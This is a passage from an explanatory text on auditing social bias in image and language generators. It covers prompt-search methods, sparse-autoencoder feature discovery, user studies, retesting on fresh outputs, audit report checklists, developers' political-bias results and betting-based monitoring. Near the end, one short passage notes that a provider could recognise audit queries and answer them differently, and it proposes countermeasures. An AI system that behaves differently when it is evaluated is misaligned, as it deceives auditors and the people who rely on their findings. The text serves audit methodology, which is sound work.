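4. For each version, they find the image that matches it best, and take the fourth-lowest of these 15 best matches. A low value means that the images leave out several of the versions.
5. For each image, they find the version that matches it best, and again take the fourth-lowest value.

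The score is the average of the two values, divided by the average similarity in the table:

score = ½ [ Q(maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ) + Q(maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ) ] / mean(Sᵢⱼ)

Q means taking the fourth-lowest value. A lower score means a narrower set of images. At a score of 1, the image that best matches a neglected version does so no better than a typical image matches a typical version. The prompts the search found scored about 1.01 to 1.02.

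The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeatedly keeping the best and altering them. It starts with 15 short prompts from a language model and keeps the five with the lowest scores. The language model then writes two variations of each, for example by changing a doctor to a dentist, and adds five unrelated prompts. Each round takes 225 images. Over 25 rounds, the search found narrower prompts than generating 15 unrelated prompts each round did.

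Most of what the search found has little to do with people. FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. The most common gaps were in the picture's setting. To find social biases, the researchers told the language model to vary gender, race and age. The search then found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell drew 15 male scientists, and one for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only white toddlers with light hair. This method again relies on a fixed list of attributes, although the search still chooses the prompts.

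Cohen and colleagues give examples of what *OpenBias* misses. For "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", it generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the pictures didn't show a person. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it proposed the kind of animal and the basket's material as possible biases, then dropped both because the prompt specified them. The more specific versions of that prompt put the hedgehog in a rustic cabin and on a rocky outcrop, which showed how similar the original pictures were.

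The numerical comparison is less convincing. The researchers used their score to rank 40 occupations by how narrow Stable Diffusion's portraits were, and compared that ranking with how uneven each occupation's gender split is in the US workforce. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for *OpenBias*. With only 40 occupations, the 95% interval for the 0.72 runs from about 0.5 to 0.85. The researchers had also tried three models for matching texts to images and kept CLIP because it did best on this same test, where the other two gave 0.63 and 0.62.

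Their user study is better evidence that the search works. People compared 15 images from a prompt the search had found with 15 from a random prompt, and chose the set that looked less biased. A majority chose the images from the search's prompt in only four of 40 comparisons.

The score also depends on the language model's versions of a prompt, which can contradict the prompt itself. For "A landmark in daylight", they included a cityscape in artificial light, so a generator that correctly showed daylight would appear to have missed a version.

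### Looking inside the generator

To find attributes that a model has learned but seldom shows, *RAIGen* starts from the generator's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it draws. For a single prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", the procedure is:

1. Generate 5,000 images and record the activations at the network's narrowest layer. In Stable Diffusion, this layer divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid and has 1,280 numbers for each square.
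2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these lists of numbers. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a few features out of a large set, here 20,480. Because only a few can be active at once, many features come to represent one recognisable thing, such as curly hair.
3. Keep the 2,048 broadest features. The researchers use a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which trains this group to rebuild the activations roughly on its own. An ordinary autoencoder gave them separate features for the left eye and the right eye.
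4. Score the features, remove near-duplicates, and have a language model describe the highest-scoring ones from the images that activate them most.

The score combines two measurements. The activation frequency, νᵢ, is the share of images in which feature i is active. For the distinctiveness, dᵢ, the researchers average the CLIP representations of the images, giving more weight to those in which the feature is more active, and measure how far the result is from the plain average of all the images. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and then calculate:

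minority score = dᵢ × (1 − νᵢ)

A feature with a distinctiveness of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.05 scores 0.76. If its frequency were 0.9, it would score only 0.08 because it would be common. A feature with a frequency of 0.05 but a distinctiveness of 0.1 is probably noise, and it also scores low, at about 0.10.

The researchers first tested whether a rarely active feature represents something rare. In artificial data with known frequencies, the rank correlation between how often a feature was active and how often the thing it represented occurred was 0.991. Real images are messier, as a comparison of three ways to rank features for the doctor prompt shows:

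| Features ranked by | Share with a recognisable meaning | Average share of images showing the attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarity alone | 37.5% | 8% |
| Distinctiveness alone | 90% | 26% |
| Minority score | 80% | 15% |

Each row covers only about ten features, but the pattern makes sense, because a feature can be rarely active for reasons unrelated to any visible attribute, and a distinctive attribute can be common.

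In the main test, on ten occupations, the attributes that *RAIGen* found appeared in 20.5% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 19.4% from SDXL, a larger version. Those from *OpenBias* appeared in 94.1%. *OpenBias* looks for attributes that dominate the images, so the gap doesn't show that either method is better. "Rare" here can mean one image in five, far more common than the caricatures discussed earlier. When 25 people each checked ten images per occupation, an attribute appeared on average in 0.7 of the ten images for chief executives and 2.6 for sheriffs.

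A simpler method was worse at finding rare attributes. The researchers sorted SDXL's images into 50 groups by overall similarity and described the ten smallest. Across six occupations, the attributes they found this way appeared in an average of 44% of images (the paper prints 37%), compared with 18% for *RAIGen*.

Some of the discoveries would be hard to predict. For "a photo of an assistant", the method found that 15% of SDXL's images contained cats or dogs. It also revealed a trade-off between versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 rarely showed women or Black people as doctors, and version 2.1 partly corrected this. But SDXL placed most doctors in the same kind of clinical office, while the earlier models had also shown bookshelves and hospital corridors. An audit of gender and race alone would miss that loss of variety.

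The method takes a lot of computing time. One prompt takes about 72 minutes on a single high-end chip, mostly to generate the images, so the worked audit's 100 prompts would take five days and 500,000 images. With 1,000 images per prompt instead of 5,000, only half of the top features had a recognisable meaning. Auditors also need access to the activations, which rules out most commercial services. On FLUX.1 Schnell, which has a different design, more of the high-scoring features had no clear meaning.

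*RAIGen* also excludes any attribute that the model never produces for the prompt, because the researchers reason that the model doesn't represent it. That isn't always true, since a model may draw something on request that it never draws by default. FLUX.1 Schnell drew 15 male scientists for one prompt, but it drew women when Cohen and colleagues asked for them. If it also drew no women in 5,000 images, the bias would be as extreme as possible, but nothing in those images would reveal it.

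Language models can help find groups that are almost or entirely absent from a generator's images. An adapted version of *OpenBias* proposed attributes that people might expect but not see, including non-binary cashiers and Hispanic teachers. The proposed attributes appeared in about 2% of the occupation images.

### What users notice

Users sometimes find biases that researchers haven't thought to test, as the Reddit user did with Google's advice about being "alone with" people of different nationalities. An interface can help by showing many outputs together. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Zeno*, gave a non-technical researcher a tool for filtering two million images that Stable Diffusion had made from users' prompts. A search for prompts with the word "scientist" brought up only images of men. The researcher had previously checked systems one query at a time, and could now see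 dozens of examples at once. The researcher also recalled from earlier work that search engine users often found problems none of the researchers had considered.

In *MIRAGE*, Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed five people pictures from one image generator and then from four. One participant, who asked for "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh", noticed only that everyone in the first generator's pictures was outdoors. With all four sets on screen, the same participant saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes, while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks. For "A fancy dinner party", participants had expected white men, but they also noticed that every table was long and rectangular, in a Western style, rather than round, as is common in Asian cultures.

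These are useful leads, but the study can't show that comparing generators helped. Everyone saw the single generator first, so they may have noticed more later because they had seen more pictures and looked for longer. A second group could look at the same number of pictures from one generator to settle this.

Taking part may also make people more alert to bias. Seventeen people who had used *WeAudit* (2025), a similar tool, answered a survey four months after their session. Fifteen said the session had changed their awareness of how image generators can cause harm, and about half had since looked for bias in AI systems in daily life. The survey didn't measure how many of the biases they reported were real.

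### Confirming a discovery on fresh outputs

The most striking result of a search can be due to chance alone, like the inflated gaps described earlier. Suppose auditors generate 100 images for each of 1,000 prompts, and the true share of men is 50% for every prompt. The most skewed prompt will typically show about 67 people of the same gender. Say it is "a photo of a beekeeper", with 67 men. Tested alone, this result has a p-value of about 0.0009, so auditors who ignored the other 999 prompts would report a clear bias.

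Now they generate 100 new images of beekeepers. Since the true share is 50%, the expected number of men is back to 50, and the count has a 96% chance of being between 40 and 60. If the true share were 67%, the new sample would have about a 92% chance of containing at least 61 men.

The auditors mustn't combine the two samples, because the result would still include the luck that made the beekeepers stand out. If the new sample had 50 men, the total would be 117 out of 200, for a p-value of about 0.02.

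In practice, auditors would retest several prompts. If they retest the 20 most skewed, they need a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests instead of 1,000. A prompt then counts as biased if at least 66 of its 100 new images show the same gender, rather than 71. The retest takes 2,000 images, compared with 100,000 for the search.

Before generating the new images, the auditors should write down the prompt, the attribute, the direction of the suspected bias and how they will label it. If they change any of these after seeing the results, they are again searching for a bias rather than testing one. To support a claim about beekeepers in general, they should also use new wordings of the prompt. People should label the new images, because if software labelled everyone in a beekeeper's veil as a man in the first sample, it will repeat the error in the new one.

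Ten of the 18 machine learning practitioners Cabrera and colleagues interviewed already do something similar, building test sets to find out how common a suspected failure is.

Fresh outputs matter most when the search uses few images per prompt. A balanced generator would draw 15 people of the same gender only about once in 16,000 prompts. But Cohen and colleagues ran 50 searches of 25 rounds for each model, or 18,750 prompts, which is enough for such a result to turn up by chance. The male scientists they found are probably not a fluke, since Gupta and Brown found few women among the scientists drawn by other models. The finding that dogs appear on grass is less certain. Even if no search had singled out that prompt, 15 out of 15 would be compatible with the model placing up to 18% of dogs elsewhere.

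### What each search can miss

| Search | Source of ideas | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list | The auditors | Any attribute not on the list |
| *OpenBias* | A language model | Biases that the language model doesn't propose or the labelling model can't see |
| Cohen and colleagues | A language model's versions of each prompt | Options that few versions mention, and differences that CLIP barely registers |
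| Vice and colleagues | Captions of the outputs | Details that captions leave out |
| *RAIGen* | The generator's activations | Attributes that never appear for the prompt |
| Users | Their own experience | Small differences in shares, rare outputs, and biases outside the participants' experience |

Whether an audit notices the missing wheelchairs depends on the method. *RAIGen* can't find the gap if the generator never draws a judge in a wheelchair, but *OpenBias* can if the language model proposes disability as a possible bias. The score of Cohen and colleagues would hardly change if only one of the 15 versions mentioned a wheelchair, because it uses the fourth-lowest match and ignores the three below it. A wheelchair user looking through the pictures might notice the gap at once, but probably wouldn't guess that 15% of the pictures of assistants contain cats or dogs, which *RAIGen* found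 without being told to look for animals.

The auditors would still have to confirm that the wheelchairs are missing. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 new images without a wheelchair to conclude that the true share of images with one is below 1%.

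## Writing and reading the report of a passed audit

If the generator in the worked audit passes, readers of the report need to know which version the auditors tested, how they labelled the images and how large a bias they could have missed. The table lists what a defensible report contains, with invented results filled in.

| Part of the report | Worked audit |
| --- | --- |
| System and settings | Version 3.2 as users get it in the app, with default guidance, prompt revision on and a new seed for each image |
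| Dates | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Prompt population | English requests for a picture of someone at work, from the app's October logs. The auditors drew 100 at random and generated 100 images for each. |
| Attribute and labeller | Perceived gender. Two people labelled each image and a third settled disagreements. |
| Missing outputs | No refusals. The auditors left out 120 images in which the labellers couldn't tell. |
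| Reference and tolerance | 50% women on average over all requests, within 5 points |
| Result | 49% women, with a 90% interval from 45.2% to 52.8% |
| Number of tests | One for the verdict, and 100 for single occupations with a Bonferroni correction |
| Smallest bias detectable with 80% power | 6 points for the overall average, 21 points for one occupation |

The auditors could summarise this as follows:

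> In early November 2026, women made up about 49% of the people version 3.2 showed in response to English requests for someone at work. This meets the criterion of 45% to 55% for the average over all requests. Of the 100 occupations tested, 48 differed significantly from an even split, so the result does not apply to single occupations. The auditors did not test other attributes, other languages or how the generator depicts men and women. They could have missed a skew confined to fewer than about 3% of requests.

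A press release about the same audit might read:

> An independent audit of 10,000 images found no gender bias in our image generator.

The number of images is correct, but it greatly overstates the audit's precision. With the r of 0.2 used earlier, the 10,000 images give only as much precision as about 481 independent ones. That r also means that the occupations' true shares have a variance of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or a standard deviation of 22 points. An average near 50% is therefore compatible with mostly male plumbers and mostly female nurses, and about half of the occupations should fail when tested separately, as they did here.

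An audit this small can also easily fail to pass a good generator. If the true average were exactly 50%, the interval would fit inside the tolerance only if the estimate fell between 48.75% and 51.25%, which would happen about 42% of the time. If the result had been inconclusive, the report would have needed to include the 42% figure too.

### OpenAI's political bias results

Developers usually leave out some of these parts when they publish results about their own text generators. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The topics came from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. GPT-5 thinking, itself one of the tested models, graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including presenting political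 opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's slant.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores for two older models, o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107), and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The sample supports comparisons between models on American political questions in English, without web search. Its precision depends more on the number of topics (100) than on the number of questions (500), because the five versions of each topic aren't independent. The scores are harder to interpret on their own, since even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't score 0. OpenAI also doesn't set a tolerance for deciding whether a model passes.

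OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Such a sample reflects what users experience better than any set of test questions, but OpenAI doesn't give its size or dates, a confidence interval, the grader's error rates, or the score at which a response counted as biased.

The sample size matters because the rate is so low. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have needed 30,000 independent responses, none of them biased, to put the upper bound at 0.01%. If the grader had flagged three responses, OpenAI would have needed about 77,500 for the same bound.

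A grader that wrongly flagged one neutral response in 1,000 would have produced at least ten times the reported rate, so false flags must be very rare unless OpenAI corrected for them. But the estimate doesn't limit how many biased responses the grader missed. If it caught half of them, the true rate would be twice the reported rate.

The denominator includes every response, whether about immigration or a recipe, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones, which is the figure someone who discusses politics with ChatGPT would want.

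People may also see bias in output that a grader rates as unbiased. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular language models. The study came before GPT-5 and measured users' impressions, while OpenAI's grader applied the company's own definition of objectivity, so the results don't contradict each other. A reader who cares about public trust would give more weight to the Stanford study.

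### Names, paired requests and images

For its 2026 system card on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested whether the model treats users differently because of their names. A simulated user gives a name more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o, an older model, grades the answers for differences that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic and divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias in typical use.

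That factor may be wrong for another model. Some of the hard prompts will have been selected by chance or because of quirks of GPT-4o-mini, so a new model would tend to do better on them even if it were equally biased in general. Suppose the new model shows a harmful difference on 2% of the hard prompts, and this is only four times its rate on ordinary ones. Its rate in ordinary use would then be 0.5%, but OpenAI's method would give 0.2%.

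OpenAI could check the factor by running the name test on prompts from ordinary conversations. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI already estimates rates of disallowed content from user traffic with identifying details removed, and the same traffic could supply the prompts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a paired test of political even-handedness. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Another Claude model judges whether the two answers engage with their requests with similar depth and quality. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9%.

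If these scores are shares of independent pairs, their 95% margins of error are about 0.7 and 1.2 points. The real margins are probably somewhat wider because pairs on the same topic may get similar results, but the improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance. Mythos 5.1 also refused fewer of the political requests, 2.1% compared with 5.1%. Anthropic separately tested the model with its consumer app's system prompt, which is good practice because that prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed.

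A model's score can also change with the grader, even if its answers stay the same. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to grade a subsample of 250 prompts from an earlier round. GPT-5 and the other grader differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

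The Mythos 5.1 card also includes results on BBQ, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost perfectly while still producing stereotyped stories. Mythos 5.1 was right on 100% of the questions where the correct answer is "unknown" and on 89.9% of those where the text gives the answer. On the second type, it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would have confirmed a stereotype. Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions or a margin of error for these results, although it gives margins for many of the child safety and mental health results in the same card.

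In 2022, OpenAI found that a change to DALL·E 2 made users 12 times more likely to see people of diverse backgrounds in its images. This result is even harder to interpret. The original rate can't have been above about 8%, because 12 times that is about 100%. But without knowing the original rate, a reader can't tell whether the new one was 12% or nearly 100%.

The audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by Rahman and colleagues meets more of the checklist, including a reference and tolerance set in advance, and an interval for the verdict. They also specify the evidence a provider should hand over, including the prompts, seeds, guidance scales, sampler settings and records of where the model came from. However, the audit covers only three prompts, and its intervals don't account for errors by CLIP, which scored the images. The audit can support a verdict on "lawyer" at the tested settings, but not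 on occupations in general.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies to the system the auditors tested, and many systems change within months. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and published new safety evaluations. It ran them at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. The bias result in the original system card doesn't automatically apply to the updated model, and a result at low reasoning settings may not hold for users who choose higher settings.

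A company can also change the instructions for prompt revision but keep the same image model. Since revision alone can put stereotypes into pictures, such a change should void an earlier pass, just as a new model does. Outside auditors may not notice the change unless the company announces it or lets them see the revised prompts.

A pass can stop being valid when users' requests change, even if the whole system stays the same. Suppose that half of the requests in the worked audit are for occupations in which 30% of the images show women, and the other half are for occupations in which 68% do. The average is 49%, so the generator passes. If the first group grows to 70% of requests, the average falls to 41.4%, well outside the tolerance. The auditors could discover this without new images if they had kept the results for each occupation and could get the new request frequencies.

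A report should therefore name the changes that would invalidate it and set a date for the next audit. Anthropic has published assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, which covers new versions but not changes in use. Because Anthropic also updates the tests, an older model's scores can differ from one system card to the next. Readers should therefore compare models within one card rather than take each model's score from its own card.

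### Monitoring with a running bet

Auditors who use small samples can check a generator more often, but repeated testing produces false alarms. If they test a fair generator every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A Bonferroni correction would fix this only if they knew in advance how many tests they would run.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that auditors can check after every observation and stop whenever they like. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. In each round, the auditors observe one result from each group, Y₀ and Y₁, both between 0 and 1, and update the stake:

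new stake = old stake × [ 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁) ]

The gambler chooses λ before seeing the results. Its sign shows which group the gambler expects to score higher, and its size determines how much of the stake is at risk. If the groups have the same average, the expected value of the multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. If the averages differ and the gambler bets in the right direction without risking too much, the stake grows exponentially in the long run.

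Take the earlier example of a language model that recommends a scan for 50% of men and 40% of women with the same symptoms. Let Y₀ be 1 if the man gets the recommendation and 0 if he doesn't, let Y₁ be the same for the woman, and set λ to 0.2. The stake rises by 20% when only the man gets the scan, falls by 20% when only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. In 300 pairs, the auditors would expect 90 of the first kind and 60 of the second:

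1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

They signal bias once the stake reaches 20. If each group had received 75 scans that the other didn't, the stake would have fallen to about 0.05.

The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5% or less, however often the auditors look. Suppose the chance of reaching 20 in a fair game were higher, say 6%. A gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would then have an expected stake of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. No strategy can make an expected profit from fair bets, so the chance can't be more than 1/20. For a limit of 1%, the threshold would be 100.

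Auditors don't know the best λ in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that starts at 0 and adjusts λ after each round, keeping it between −½ and ½. The expected number of rounds is roughly proportional to:

(1/Δ²) × log( 1/(Δ²α) )

Here Δ is the gap between the groups' averages and α is the false alarm limit. Halving the gap makes detection take a little more than four times as long.

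To allow for a tolerance ε, the auditors run two bets, one for each direction, and subtract ε from the difference in each round. They signal a violation if either stake reaches 40. The waiting time then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the 10-point gap in scans would take more than four times as long to detect as with no tolerance.

If the budget runs out before the stake reaches the threshold, the auditors can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and signal bias if the stake is at least 20U. A final stake of 8 would have a 40% chance of triggering a signal. This step makes the test more sensitive without breaking the 5% limit, but a company could reasonably object to a public finding that depended on a random draw.

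Chugg and colleagues tried their betting method on models trained with credit, census and health insurance data. They compared it with a permutation test that they repeated after each new batch of data. Without a correction, the repeated test raised false alarms more than half the time in some cases. With a correction that halved the significance level after each batch, it was usually slower than betting. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting method detected the change while staying within its false alarm limit, so it suits systems that get updates, but it may miss a gap that appears only briefly.

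The method was designed for models that classify people or predict numbers, but it needs only results between 0 and 1, so it should also work for labelled outputs. To monitor the worked audit's generator, auditors could let Y₀ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and replace Y₁ with the reference of 0.5. If they draw each prompt from that week's requests and generate one image from it, changes in use will affect the stake, as will changes in the generator. A biased labeller will also affect it, so they still have to check the labels.

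A stake below 20 isn't enough to renew a pass, because the gap may be too small to have been detected yet. To renew it, auditors could instead bet against the claim that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, as in an equivalence test.

### Access and legal requirements

A provider that can recognise audit queries could answer them differently. Auditors should therefore send some through ordinary accounts at random times and compare the results with a random sample of logged outputs or, if they can get access, with outputs from a copy of the model they run themselves. If the provider generates the images, as in Rahman and colleagues' proposal, auditors can also regenerate a random sample of them from the recorded seeds and settings.

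Some laws require audits, mainly because of what a system is used for. Ajarra and Basu write that New York City's Local Law 144 mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, and that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act set transparency, risk management and auditing requirements for large-scale and high-risk systems. They illustrate the AI Act's right to an explanation with the example of a person whom a system has denied a bank loan.

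This description leaves open whether any of these laws applies to a general image or text generator. A program that draws a judge for a greeting card makes no decision about anyone, but an employer might use a general text model to rank job applicants. A report that claims legal compliance should therefore name the provision, the date from which it applies and the use the auditors tested. The worked audit couldn't support such a claim for a hiring tool, even one built by the same company, because the auditors never tested how the tool treats applicants.
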